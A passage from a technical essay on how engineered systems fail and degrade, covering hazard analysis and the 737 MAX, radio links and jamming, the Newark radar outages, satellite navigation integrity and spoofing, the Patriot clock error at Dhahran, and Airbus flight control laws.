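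The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 text with a first set of changes. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a Pentagon working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it as MIL-STD-882F or adopt non-government standards. An Air Force (2026) supplement for one of its test organisations, dated 1 May, still uses 882E with the 2023 changes.

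### Four assumptions

A calculated failure rate means what it appears to mean only if four assumptions hold.

- Engineers can list the failure modes. The FAA warns that an FMEA of components typically finds only the dominant ones. In 2008 a unit on a Qantas Airbus sent brief spikes of false angle-of-attack data, a pattern whose effects the designers had not fully considered. The Department of Defense's FMEA procedure excludes software altogether, and a learned model is harder still to break down into modes.
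- They know the rates. For design errors and crew mistakes, they do not.
- They have modelled dependence. The example with three computers shows how little dependence it takes to dominate the result.
- They can trace the effects of each mode. Several failure conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic in combination, and the outcome often depends on what people do.

The last assumption is weakest where a pilot has to act. The FAA has specialists review whether crews will recognise the alert and have time to respond, with simulator or flight tests in complex cases. If the alert seems recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew acts correctly, and the fault tree then includes no chance of pilot error.

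### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wing, which tend to push the nose up when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. The airplane had two angle-of-attack vanes, but MCAS used only one on any flight. Boeing first allowed it to move the stabiliser up to 0.6 degrees at a time, for high-speed manoeuvres, and later up to 2.5 degrees at low speed.

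Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would notice the nose dropping, reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel and, if it continued, cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The ban on single failures applies only to catastrophic conditions, so the major classification allowed the design to rely on one vane.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the failed vane that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a false angle reading, which include a control column that shakes to warn of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude are unreliable. A US House of Representatives committee later found that in a 2012 simulator session,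 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and had judged the result catastrophic.

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack vane on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The stall warning began at take-off, and once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots raised it again, but MCAS could restart five seconds after they released the trim switches. They countered it more than twenty times before the airplane hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a false reading from the left vane set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

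The main mistake was in tracing the effects of an angle-of-attack vane that reads high. That failure is an obvious row in an FMEA, and an unusual failure rate was not the main trouble. The classification depended on how pilots would behave, but the tests left out most of what they would be dealing with. The pilots' response was the safeguard against the failure, yet the same bad vane that set off MCAS also produced false alerts, which made the correct response harder to find. A fault tree can easily miss this dependence.

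Boeing's revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack vanes and stays off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A faulty vane can therefore disable MCAS, but the airplane can fly without it. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

In 2020 Congress told the FAA to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilot response times more clearly, and the 2024 guidance reflects that. Manufacturers now have to work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. They may still assume a correct response if the review supports it, so the quality of the analysis depends on the quality of the review.

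### Accidents with no broken part

*Engineering a Safer World* (2011), by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, raises the more basic objection that methods built around component failure miss accidents in which every component works as specified. One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the jolt of its legs unfolding probably caused sensor signals that the software interpreted as touchdown, leading it to shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Sensors of that type were known to give such signals, and the software followed its requirements. Engineers could rate both the sensors and the software as perfectly reliable in an FMEA and still not foresee the crash.

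MCAS is a mixed case. An angle-of-attack vane failed, but the software then behaved as Boeing had designed it to, including when it activated again after the pilots had corrected it.

Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back. People and organisations appear in it along with computers. For each command, they ask whether it would be hazardous to:

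- leave it out;
- give it at all in some situations;
- give it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stop it too soon or continue it too long.

These questions resemble the Department of Defense's prompts for finding failure modes, but STPA applies them to commands, even when nothing has broken. The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about. For example, a sensor may be broken, or the controller, whether a computer or a person, may have a wrong picture of the situation.

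For MCAS, unsafe commands include lowering the nose when the angle of attack is normal and lowering it again after the pilots have raised it. The diagram would also include the pilots and what they know about the airplane. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew of the Lion Air flight had no way of knowing that it existed. The analysis leads directly to design rules, such as one that MCAS must never command more movement than the pilots can counter. These problems are easier to see after the accidents, and an analyst who believed Boeing's assumption about pilots could have made the same mistake in an STPA.

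Many safety engineers answer that the two approaches complement each other. STPA produces requirements but no probabilities, so engineers cannot use it to show that the probability of a catastrophic condition stays below 10⁻⁹ per hour or to decide how often a mechanic should test a comparator. Leveson replies that a made-up probability for software or human behaviour is worse than none. That is a good reason to keep such numbers out of a fault tree, but it does not apply to a vane or a circuit board, for which manufacturers have years of failure records.

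Civil practice already reflects part of Leveson's argument. In 1998 an FAA advisory group warned that methods for simple systems might not adequately cover highly integrated ones, and the FAA now expects manufacturers of complex systems to check requirements and interactions as well as component failures. A functional hazard assessment also starts from what the airplane does, before anyone has chosen the parts. For the nose-lowering function, engineers could use STPA to derive the rule that the function must switch off when the vanes disagree, then use a fault tree to check whether the comparator is reliable enough to enforce that rule.

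## Communications links: margin and the point of collapse

A radio link can go from perfect service to none without any part breaking, for example when an uncrewed aircraft flies a little too far from its operator. How suddenly the service disappears depends largely on whether the radio is analogue or digital.

An analogue radio reproduces whatever it receives, including the noise. As the aircraft flies away, the signal weakens and the noise stays about the same, so the listener hears more and more hiss. People start asking for repeats well before the voice becomes unintelligible. The hiss is a warning that nobody had to design. (FM radio is analogue too, but it has a threshold below which it gets worse quickly.)

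A digital receiver decides whether each bit is a 0 or a 1, and noise makes some of those decisions wrong. The transmitter therefore adds extra bits, calculated from the message using an error-correcting code, that let the receiver find and repair errors. Such a code might repair up to 50 wrong bits in a block of 1,000.

| Share of bits received wrongly | Average errors per block | Blocks lost |
|---|---|---|
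| 1% | 10 | Practically none |
| 3% | 30 | About 1 in 4,000 |
| 5% | 50 | Nearly half |
| 7% | 70 | More than 99 in 100 |

With the simplest modulation, a drop of about 40 percent in signal power takes the link from the second row to the last. The user notices nothing before the collapse because the code corrects all the errors. Longer blocks make the collapse steeper, since the number of errors in a long block stays closer to its average. They also make the code more efficient, so better codes tend to fail more abruptly.

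### Turning the cliff into steps

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy channel has a maximum rate, C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A good enough code can make errors as rare as the designer likes below that rate, but no code can do so above it.

Engineers usually give S/N in decibels, where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. A channel 1 MHz wide can carry about 6.7 Mbit/s at 20 dB, 1 Mbit/s at 0 dB (signal and noise equally strong) and 0.14 Mbit/s at −10 dB. A link fixed at 6 Mbit/s on this channel needs an S/N of at least 2⁶ − 1 = 63, or about 18 dB. At 17 dB the channel could still carry 5.7 Mbit/s, but the fixed link delivers nothing.

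Suppose the aircraft's signal arrives at 20 dB from 10 km away. In free space, received power falls with the square of the distance. The last column shows a link that can switch between 6, 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 Mbit/s. Both links have ideal codes.

| Distance | S/N | Channel capacity (Mbit/s) | Fixed link (Mbit/s) | Adaptive link (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 20 dB | 6.7 | 6 | 6 |
| 13 km | 17.7 dB | 5.9 | 0 | 4 |
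| 50 km | 6 dB | 2.3 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 km | 0 dB | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 316 km | −10 dB | 0.14 | 0 | 0.1 |

The technique in the last column is adaptive coding and modulation. The receiver measures the signal and reports back, and the transmitter picks the fastest setting that should work. To slow down, it puts fewer bits into each symbol or adds more error-correcting bits. The satellite standard DVB-S2 has 28 such combinations, which work at signal-to-noise ratios from about 16 dB down to about −2 dB. Because each report is slightly out of date when it arrives, the transmitter has to switch down before the signal reaches the current setting's limit.

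A slower link helps only if the aircraft sends essential data ahead of video. Flight commands and basic status reports need a few kilobits per second, while video needs megabits. If video keeps its place in the queue when the rate drops, status reports wait behind it and the operator soon sees an outdated altitude.

The margin, which is the measured S/N minus the S/N that the current setting needs, gives early warning of collapse. At 10 km the fixed link has a margin of 2 dB, which the aircraft uses up by flying about 26 percent further. The picture stays equally good over that distance, so the operator's screen has to show the margin as a number. A count of repaired bits also gives early warning. Neither helps much when a hill or the aircraft's own wing suddenly blocks the antenna.

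### Links under jamming

A jammer deliberately adds noise, and the defender can resist it by lowering the data rate. In a 1 MHz channel, a signal carrying 100 bits per second can in theory be about 14,000 times weaker than the jamming, while one carrying 6 Mbit/s has to be 63 times stronger. Real radios need a somewhat stronger signal in both cases.

Direct-sequence spread spectrum is one way to make this trade. The transmitter multiplies each bit by a long, fast pattern that looks random, which spreads the signal over the whole channel. A receiver with the same pattern recombines the pieces, while the jamming mostly averages out because it does not match the pattern.

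In frequency hopping, both radios jump between channels in a secret order. The US Army's SINCGARS radio hops more than 100 times a second over 2,320 channels. An enemy who cannot predict the order has to jam many channels at once. If the enemy blocks 10 percent of them, about 10 percent of the hops are lost, and the error-correcting code can recover the missing data. If the code can tolerate losing up to half the hops and the enemy blocks 60 percent of the channels, the link collapses.

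Both methods therefore greatly increase the margin before a link collapses, but they do not prevent collapse. They also add new ways to fail suddenly, because the radios need the same secret key and closely matched clocks. A working radio with the wrong key can lose contact immediately.

US nuclear command communications trade speed for survival to an extreme degree. The Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* (2020) describes a "thick line" for everyday use and crises, and a "thin line" designed to survive an attack. Milstar, a satellite system built for such conditions, had channels as slow as 75 bits per second. Navy E-6B aircraft can trail a wire several kilometres long to transmit at very low frequencies. These signals reach submarines a few tens of metres down, but carry no more than a few hundred bits per second. Until 2004 the Navy also had an extremely low-frequency transmitter that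 reached deeper. It took about 15 minutes to send three letters, which could tell a crew to come up for a longer message.

At 100 bits per second, a 500-bit order takes five seconds to send, while one second of 6 Mbit/s video would take almost 17 hours. Such slow channels are useful only because planners write the detailed options in advance, so the order just has to identify one and carry proof that it is genuine. The sender may get no reply, because a submarine can reveal its position by transmitting. Losing every link threatens the "always" in "Always/Never" but not the "never", because silence does not authorise a launch.

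### Knowing that the link has failed

A receiver can check each message with a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the contents. A 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion randomly damaged messages, but it cannot show that the contents are true or recent. If a computer on the aircraft freezes and keeps sending the same altitude, every copy passes the check. The receiver can detect old data with time stamps and forged commands with cryptographic authentication.

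When no messages arrive, a receiver cannot distinguish a broken link from a sender with nothing to report. The sender therefore transmits a regular "heartbeat", which the receiver monitors with a watchdog timer. If heartbeats go out every second and a healthy link loses 10 percent of them at random, an aircraft that waits for three missed heartbeats in a row will raise a false alarm about three times an hour. Waiting for six reduces this to about once in 300 hours, but at 50 metres per second the aircraft flies another 150 metres before reacting. Real interference comes in bursts, which makes false alarms more common than these figures suggest. Each end also needs its own timer, because the aircraft can stop receiving commands while the operator still receives a perfect picture.

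Once the timer runs out, the aircraft follows a plan that the operator has loaded beforehand. A typical plan for a large uncrewed aircraft has these steps:

1. Hold course briefly in case the link returns.
2. Set the transponder to code 7400, which tells US air traffic controllers that an uncrewed aircraft has lost its link.
3. Fly to a point with better reception and circle there.
4. If a set time passes without contact, fly home and land, or come down somewhere it is unlikely to hurt anyone.

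Air traffic controllers can keep other traffic clear of an aircraft that has lost its link only if they know its lost-link plan. The operator has to update that plan as the aircraft moves, or the return route may lead into a mountain. The plan also depends on the aircraft knowing its position, so it may fail if an enemy jams satellite navigation as well as the link. The plan itself can also be faulty. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from turning back. It entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control.

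### The Newark outages

Signals in cables rarely fade as radio signals do, so people notice a weakened link only if something monitors it. In July 2024 the FAA moved control of Newark's approaches from Long Island to Philadelphia. STARS, the computer system that processes the radar data, stayed in New York, and two telecommunications lines carried its output to the controllers.

A burnt copper wire caused Newark's primary data line to fail on 28 April 2025, according to AIN's *DOT Watchdog To Probe Shift of Newark ATC Management* (2025). An FAA official told the Senate that the second line "did not kick in like it was designed to do" (Claims Journal, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at a press conference that the lines were down for about 30 seconds and the radar displays took another 60 seconds to restart (Rev,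 *Newark Air Traffic Update*). At 250 knots, an aircraft covers about six nautical miles in 90 seconds, twice the usual minimum spacing near an airport.

Accounts differ on how long the radio loss lasted. Duffy said at that press conference that the frequencies came back almost immediately. Two weeks later, in *Update on the Situation at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025), he said the loss lasted 30 seconds. A source told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that controllers could not talk to pilots for a minute. One United crew called five times before getting an answer.

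The same thing happened on 9 May at about 3:55 a.m., and the FAA (2025) again put the outage at roughly 90 seconds. Duffy said that modern lines deliver data faster than the old equipment can take it, so the system has to slow the feed. When the primary line failed, the system did not slow the feed enough for the second line, which overloaded and failed too. Duffy said this while blaming the previous administration and asking Congress for money, but later events support his technical account. The FAA installed a software patch that night. When the primary line failed again on 11 May, the second line took over and the controllers kept both radar and radio.

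Controllers had several backups, but none made the loss gradual:

- The second line was meant to replace the first completely, and it carried both radar and voice. When it overloaded, both functions went together. A feed that could drop to fewer updates might have survived, much as an adaptive radio does.
- The displays turned a 30-second interruption into 90 seconds without radar. Keeping the last known positions on screen, clearly marked as old, would have left controllers something to work from.
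- Other facilities could not simply take over, since even experienced controllers need a year or more to learn new airspace. In 2020 the DOT OIG (2020), the transport department's inspector general, had already found contingency plans at three large approach-control facilities insufficient for unplanned outages.

The pilots could still fly their aircraft, and most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that does not depend on the ground. On 11 May controllers stopped traffic for 45 minutes even though the second line was working. Duffy called this "an abundance of caution", but it was reasonable because one more fault could have caused another blackout. From 20 May the FAA limited Newark to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour while runway work continued, partly because of staffing. Five of the 22 certified controllers were on trauma leave by late May, so the effects of two brief outages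 lasted for weeks.

Duffy said that the lines had already failed in October and November 2024, and that nobody had tested them properly before the move. The inspector general's later audit focused on staffing. Brodsky (2026) reports in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers* that the audit drew no clear link between the staff transfers and the outages, but found that telecommunications-related outages at Philadelphia had risen 28 percent since the move.

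In July 2025 the FAA switched to new fibre on two separate paths between New York and Philadelphia. Yet on 21 September 2026 the Philadelphia facility lost both its primary and backup lines for hours. *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems* (Funk, 2026) reports that a circuit on the primary line failed, and that when the system tried to switch to the backup, workers discovered a construction crew had cut it. No commercial flight landed at Newark from about 9:40 a.m. until after 5:20 p.m.

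An engineering professor quoted in Funk's *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights* (2026) recommended making the lines independent and perhaps adding a third. But the two faults that day had different causes, a failed circuit and a cut cable. The more basic problem was that the cut was a latent failure, undetected while the line was idle. An alarm on that line could have given controllers time to reduce traffic if the cut came early enough, and a third line would need the same alarm.

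A backup can also spread a failure. On 13 November 2026 a contractor's technician in Arkansas was installing a router on a primary fibre line that had an undetected fault. The head of the FAA told Congress that the technician forced the change through, setting off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooding the network with signals (NPR, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). Flights stopped nationwide. The contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent upgrade from copper to fibre. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) reports that the FAA had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 copper lines by May 2026 and was running the wider modernisation on 11,389 project schedules that nobody had combined.

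## Navigation: knowing how wrong the position may be

A failed radio link goes quiet, but a navigation system nearly always displays some position, so the crew needs to know how wrong that position might be. Engineers call this integrity. Alonso Alonso's *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* defines it as the measure of trust that users can place in the information a navigation system supplies. Integrity includes a timely warning when users should stop trusting that information. It differs from accuracy. A receiver that is within three metres on 999 flights but five kilometres out on the thousandth, with no warning, has excellent accuracy but poor integrity.

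### Drift at a known rate

An inertial navigation system works out an aircraft's position from a known starting point, without any outside signal. Gyroscopes track which way the aircraft is facing, and accelerometers measure how its speed changes. A computer adds up the accelerations to get velocity, then adds up the velocity to get position. Nobody can jam this process, but small sensor errors accumulate. If a gyroscope drifts by a hundredth of a degree an hour, the computed horizontal tilts by 0.6 minutes of arc each hour. One minute of arc on the Earth's surface is one nautical mile (1,852 metres), so the position drifts by about 0.6 nautical miles an hour. Typical airliner units drift by about one nautical mile an hour.

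Unlike inertial error, the error in a satellite position does not grow with time, but satellite signals are weak and easy to block. Many aircraft therefore use satellite positions to correct inertial drift. If the signals are lost, the inertial system continues from the last good position, with an error that starts small and grows.

The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) lists the largest horizontal errors that international standards allow in each phase of flight. The last column of the table below shows how long a drift of one nautical mile an hour would take to reach each limit.

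| Phase of flight | Largest allowed horizontal error | Time to drift that far |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean crossing | 4 nautical miles | 4 hours |
| Cruise over land | 2 nautical miles | 2 hours |
| Near an airport | 1 nautical mile | 1 hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 0.3 nautical miles | 18 minutes |
| Approach with vertical guidance | 40 metres | 78 seconds |

This is a clear case of graceful degradation, because the aircraft loses the most demanding operations first and the crew can work out in advance when it will lose each one. The real times are shorter than those in the table. The table uses a typical drift of one nautical mile an hour, but the crew needs a limit that the error almost never exceeds. If that limit grows three times as fast as the typical drift, every time in the table falls to a third. Distance-measuring radio beacons on the ground can reduce the error again.

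### Checking satellites against each other

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and the receiver converts the signal's travel time into a distance. The receiver's clock is much less precise than the satellites' clocks, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error.

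With only four satellites, a receiver can usually still compute a position from a bad distance measurement, and nothing in the calculation looks wrong. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses additional satellites to check for such errors. According to *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi Squared RAIM*, a receiver needs five satellites to detect a single faulty one and six to exclude it.

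Suppose a satellite's clock has failed, so the receiver's measured distance to it is wrong by 500 metres. With five satellites, the receiver can leave out each one in turn and calculate five positions. Four of them use the bad distance and are wrong in different ways. The disagreement reveals a fault, but the receiver cannot identify the correct position, so it can only raise a warning. With six satellites, it can leave out each one in turn and check whether the other five agree. They agree only when the faulty satellite is left out, so the receiver drops that satellite and continues. Similarly, two angle-of-attack vanes can reveal a fault by disagreeing, but a third is needed to identify the faulty vane.

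The amount of disagreement does not directly give the position error. *Experiences with RAIM Altitude Aided RAIM and FDI Risks and Benefits* notes that simple checks on the disagreement ignore where the satellites are in the sky. When the satellites are bunched together, a small error in one distance can move the position a long way. A fault that grows slowly is also hard to catch, especially if the receiver smooths its position over time.

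Receivers that use several countries' satellites can have 25 to 35 in view, compared with about five to ten from one country's system. The extra satellites allow much better checks, but they also raise the chance that at least one is faulty.

### A landing with published limits

Aviation standards turn integrity into three quantities:

- The protection level is a limit on the present position error, which the receiver calculates from the satellites' geometry and the expected signal errors. The true error should exceed it without warning only with a tiny, stated probability.
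- The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the crew getting a warning.

The receiver cannot measure its true error, so it compares the protection level with the alert limit. If the protection level is higher, the aircraft must not use the guidance, even though the actual error is probably small.

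One example is the LPV-200 approach, which, according to the European Space Agency (ESA), can guide an aircraft down to 200 feet (61 metres) above the runway before the pilots need to see the ground. In Europe it depends on EGNOS, a network of ground stations that checks GPS signals and broadcasts corrections and warnings through other satellites. If the position error exceeds the alert limits of 40 metres horizontally or 35 metres vertically, the system must warn the pilots within six seconds. The probability of such an error without a timely warning must not exceed 2 in 10 million per approach.

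The receiver calculates the vertical protection level by multiplying the estimated standard deviation of the vertical error by 5.33. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one in ten million is larger than the protection level.

| Estimated standard deviation | Vertical protection level | Below 35 metres? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16 m | Yes, the approach can continue |
| 5 m | 27 m | Yes |
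| 7 m | 37 m | No, the crew must stop using the vertical guidance |

An airliner flying at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope descends about 23 metres in six seconds. If its guidance is 35 metres too low, it will be 26 metres above runway level where it should be at 61. That leaves little room for a late warning. Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS* reports that EGNOS may use 5.2 of the six seconds allowed for an alert, leaving 0.8 for the aircraft's display.

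When the protection level is too high, the crew can climb away and try again, or use a less precise approach that requires them to see the runway from higher up. The European Union accepts more of these interruptions in its EGNOS service than the international standard allows. The standard limits the chance of losing the service in any 15 seconds to 8 in a million, while the European Union commits only to keeping it below 1 in 10,000 in the core of the EGNOS area. EGNOS still meets the integrity requirement in full. Putting integrity ahead of uninterrupted service is sensible because a false position can cause a crash, while an interrupted approach wastes time and fuel.

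### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming overwhelms satellite signals with noise, as it does on a communications link. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), says that crews typically notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving signals. The aircraft can then fall back on its inertial system or ground beacons.

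Spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. If the counterfeits are consistent with each other, RAIM detects no error, because all the measured distances fit the same false position. RAIM assumes that satellites fail separately, but a spoofer is a common cause that affects them all. The protection level can stay at a few metres while the position is far off. Honeywell Aerospace's *Spoofing and Jamming* describes position jumps of 50 to several hundred miles. IATA, the main airline trade association, reports in its *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) that false positions sometimes trigger no cockpit warning.

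On many aircraft the inertial system takes corrections from the satellites, so it is not a fully independent check on them. A computer can easily reject a satellite position that jumps 50 miles in one second, but a false position that moves away at one mile an hour is much harder to reject because it looks like the inertial drift that the satellites are there to correct. According to the aviation blog techntrek (2026), summarising an FAA guide, an inertial system can absorb the false position and keep reporting it after the real signals return, until someone realigns the system. Even when the inertial system is unaffected, satellite receivers can be slow to recover. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases.

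Spoofing can also trigger false terrain warnings, because the forward-looking part of a terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map. If the position is false, the system may give a "PULL UP" warning at cruising altitude. EASA reports that some crews have responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings also take priority over warnings about other aircraft, so a crew could climb towards traffic without hearing the traffic alert. According to the FAA's *GPS Interference*, crews cannot mute or turn down terrain warnings, and must either ignore them or fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre. Crews can get into the habit of ignoring them. In findings published by ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, a working group named this habit as its greatest concern, because the warnings can stay faulty even after satellite reception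 returns.

### How common interference has become

IATA's flight data show that losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and 57.1 in 2025 (provisional). The worldwide rate doubled and then nearly levelled off, but the problem got much worse in some regions. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reports that interference affected about 7.5 percent of flights in six flight regions around the Baltic in May 2024, and 27.4 percent in April 2025. The number of affected flights rose from 23,438 in January 2025 to 41,282 in April.

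Six neighbouring countries supplied those figures, but the UN's telecommunications agency separately concluded that the interference came from Russian territory. Moscow denies jamming, according to The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025). In October 2025 ICAO's member states endorsed findings that interference from Russia and North Korea breached the main treaty on civil aviation.

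More recent data come from airliners, which broadcast their position along with an integrity category from 0 to 11. A category of 11 means the position is good to within 7.5 metres, and 0 means it could be more than 20 nautical miles out. EASA looks for areas where the category suddenly drops below 7 for several aircraft. In the week to 25 November 2026, it listed 43 affected flight regions, from Helsinki to Bangkok.

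Both methods detect jamming much better than spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may still report a good signal and a high integrity category. EASA therefore also looks for aircraft whose reported positions imply impossible speeds, and IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing. Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* gives increases of 67 percent in jamming reports and 193 percent in spoofing reports between 2023 and 2025. Crews learning to recognise spoofing may account for some of the rise, and the reports leave out any case that nobody noticed.

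Most of EASA's recommended measures restore independence from satellite signals. It wants countries to keep ground beacons and instrument landing systems working, and crews to compare both position and time with sources other than satellites. Before a flight enters an affected area, the airline should check that the backup equipment works and that any backup replacing a broken system does not rely on satellites. The July 2026 revision added standard phrases for pilots and controllers to use. IATA also wants controllers to get automatic warnings when an aircraft's pressure altitude, which spoofing does not affect, shows that it is too low. In the United States, GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found that the FAA had no defined way to detect all such threats in real time.

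### The Patriot at Dhahran

A weapon system also needs a measure of how reliable a position is, including the position of its target. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that another 97 people were hurt and that no Patriot interceptors had been launched. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in the clock of the Patriot battery protecting the local air base.

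The Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will appear next and examines only that region, called the range gate. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and continues tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer discards the radar data that contain the missile.

The prediction depends on the target's velocity and the time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the computer truncated it to fit a 24-bit register. The truncation introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second per count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error was 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half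 a kilometre.

If all the times had carried the same error, subtracting one from another would have largely cancelled it out. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into some parts of the software but not others, so the errors no longer cancelled.

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Could the battery track a Scud? |
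|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 s | 7 m | Yes |
| 8 | 0.028 s | 55 m | Yes, but the target was off centre |
| 20 | 0.069 s | 137 m | No |
| 48 | 0.165 s | 330 m | No |
| 100 | 0.343 s | 687 m | No |

The gate shifted gradually, by about seven metres an hour, which is 270 times slower than the drift of a typical airliner's inertial system. But the battery lost its ability to track a Scud suddenly, when the shift reached about half the gate's width. Nothing compared the growing error with that limit in the way that a receiver compares its protection level with the alert limit. By the time the Scud arrived, the battery had been unable to track one for about 80 hours, and nothing in GAO's account suggests that its operators had any warning.

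The Patriot's designers had expected it to face aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound and stayed where it was. On 11 February the office that managed the Patriot's software received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, but Army officials did not calculate this. They assumed that other users were not running their batteries for so long.

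They corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long was too long. Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and interrupted coverage for less than five minutes a day. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

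The data that exposed the drift came from Israeli batteries, whose commanders used data recorders. US commanders could have collected the same data, but the Patriot had no built-in recorder and they had decided against attaching portable ones because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down unexpectedly.

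## Flight control: stepping down to simpler laws

The Patriot battery at Dhahran kept using the same tracking method long after its clock error had made that method useless. Airbus designs its flight control computers to switch to a simpler method when they lose measurements the current one needs.

These aircraft are fly-by-wire, meaning the pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the elevators, ailerons and other surfaces. A control law is the rule that turns stick movements into surface movements. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an Airbus A330 accident, describes three such laws.

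| Law | Effect of pulling back on the sidestick | Automatic protection | Main measurements needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The computers move the elevators by whatever amount gives the upward acceleration that the pilot commanded | Against stalling, excessive speed, extreme pitch or bank, and overloading the structure | Angle of attack, airspeed, attitude, acceleration |
| Alternate | Usually the same | Against overloading the structure. Stall protection is lost, and other protections are lost or work in a reduced form | Acceleration and rotation |
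| Direct | The elevators move in proportion to the stick | None | Positions of the stick and the elevators |

The simpler laws need fewer measurements because they do less. Stall protection lowers the nose when the angle of attack gets too high, so a false angle could make it lower the nose in normal flight, as MCAS did. If the computers can't get a reliable angle, dropping the protection is safer. In direct law, a false airspeed or angle of attack has no effect on the controls, but the pilots have to keep the airplane out of a stall themselves. They also have to trim the airplane by hand, a job the computers normally do by moving the horizontal stabiliser. If every computer fails, the pilots can still raise and lower the nose with a mechanical trim wheel.

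The A330 has three primary and two secondary flight control computers. Each has two channels that do the same calculation, and a computer stops performing a task if the two results differ for too long. Another computer then takes over, so losing one computer does not normally change the control law. Losing two of the three sources of air data puts the airplane in alternate law, and losing all three inertial sources puts it in direct law.

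When the law changes to alternate, the crew hears a chime and sees an amber light, a message that protections are lost, and amber crosses on the main flight displays. The stall warning then becomes more important. In normal law it sounds only at an angle of attack of 23 degrees, because the automatic protection should act well before that. In the other two laws its threshold depends on the flight conditions.

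The crew is not alerted to every loss of redundancy. For example, if a primary computer rejects one of the three air data sources because its readings differ from those of the other two, the crew gets no message.

A step down is safe only if the computers detect the fault, the change itself does not disturb the airplane, and the pilots can fly with what remains.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. At 12:40 local time, one of its three air data inertial reference units (ADIRUs), which measure the airplane's speed, altitude, angle of attack and motion, began sending false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots got false warnings of a stall and of excessive speed.

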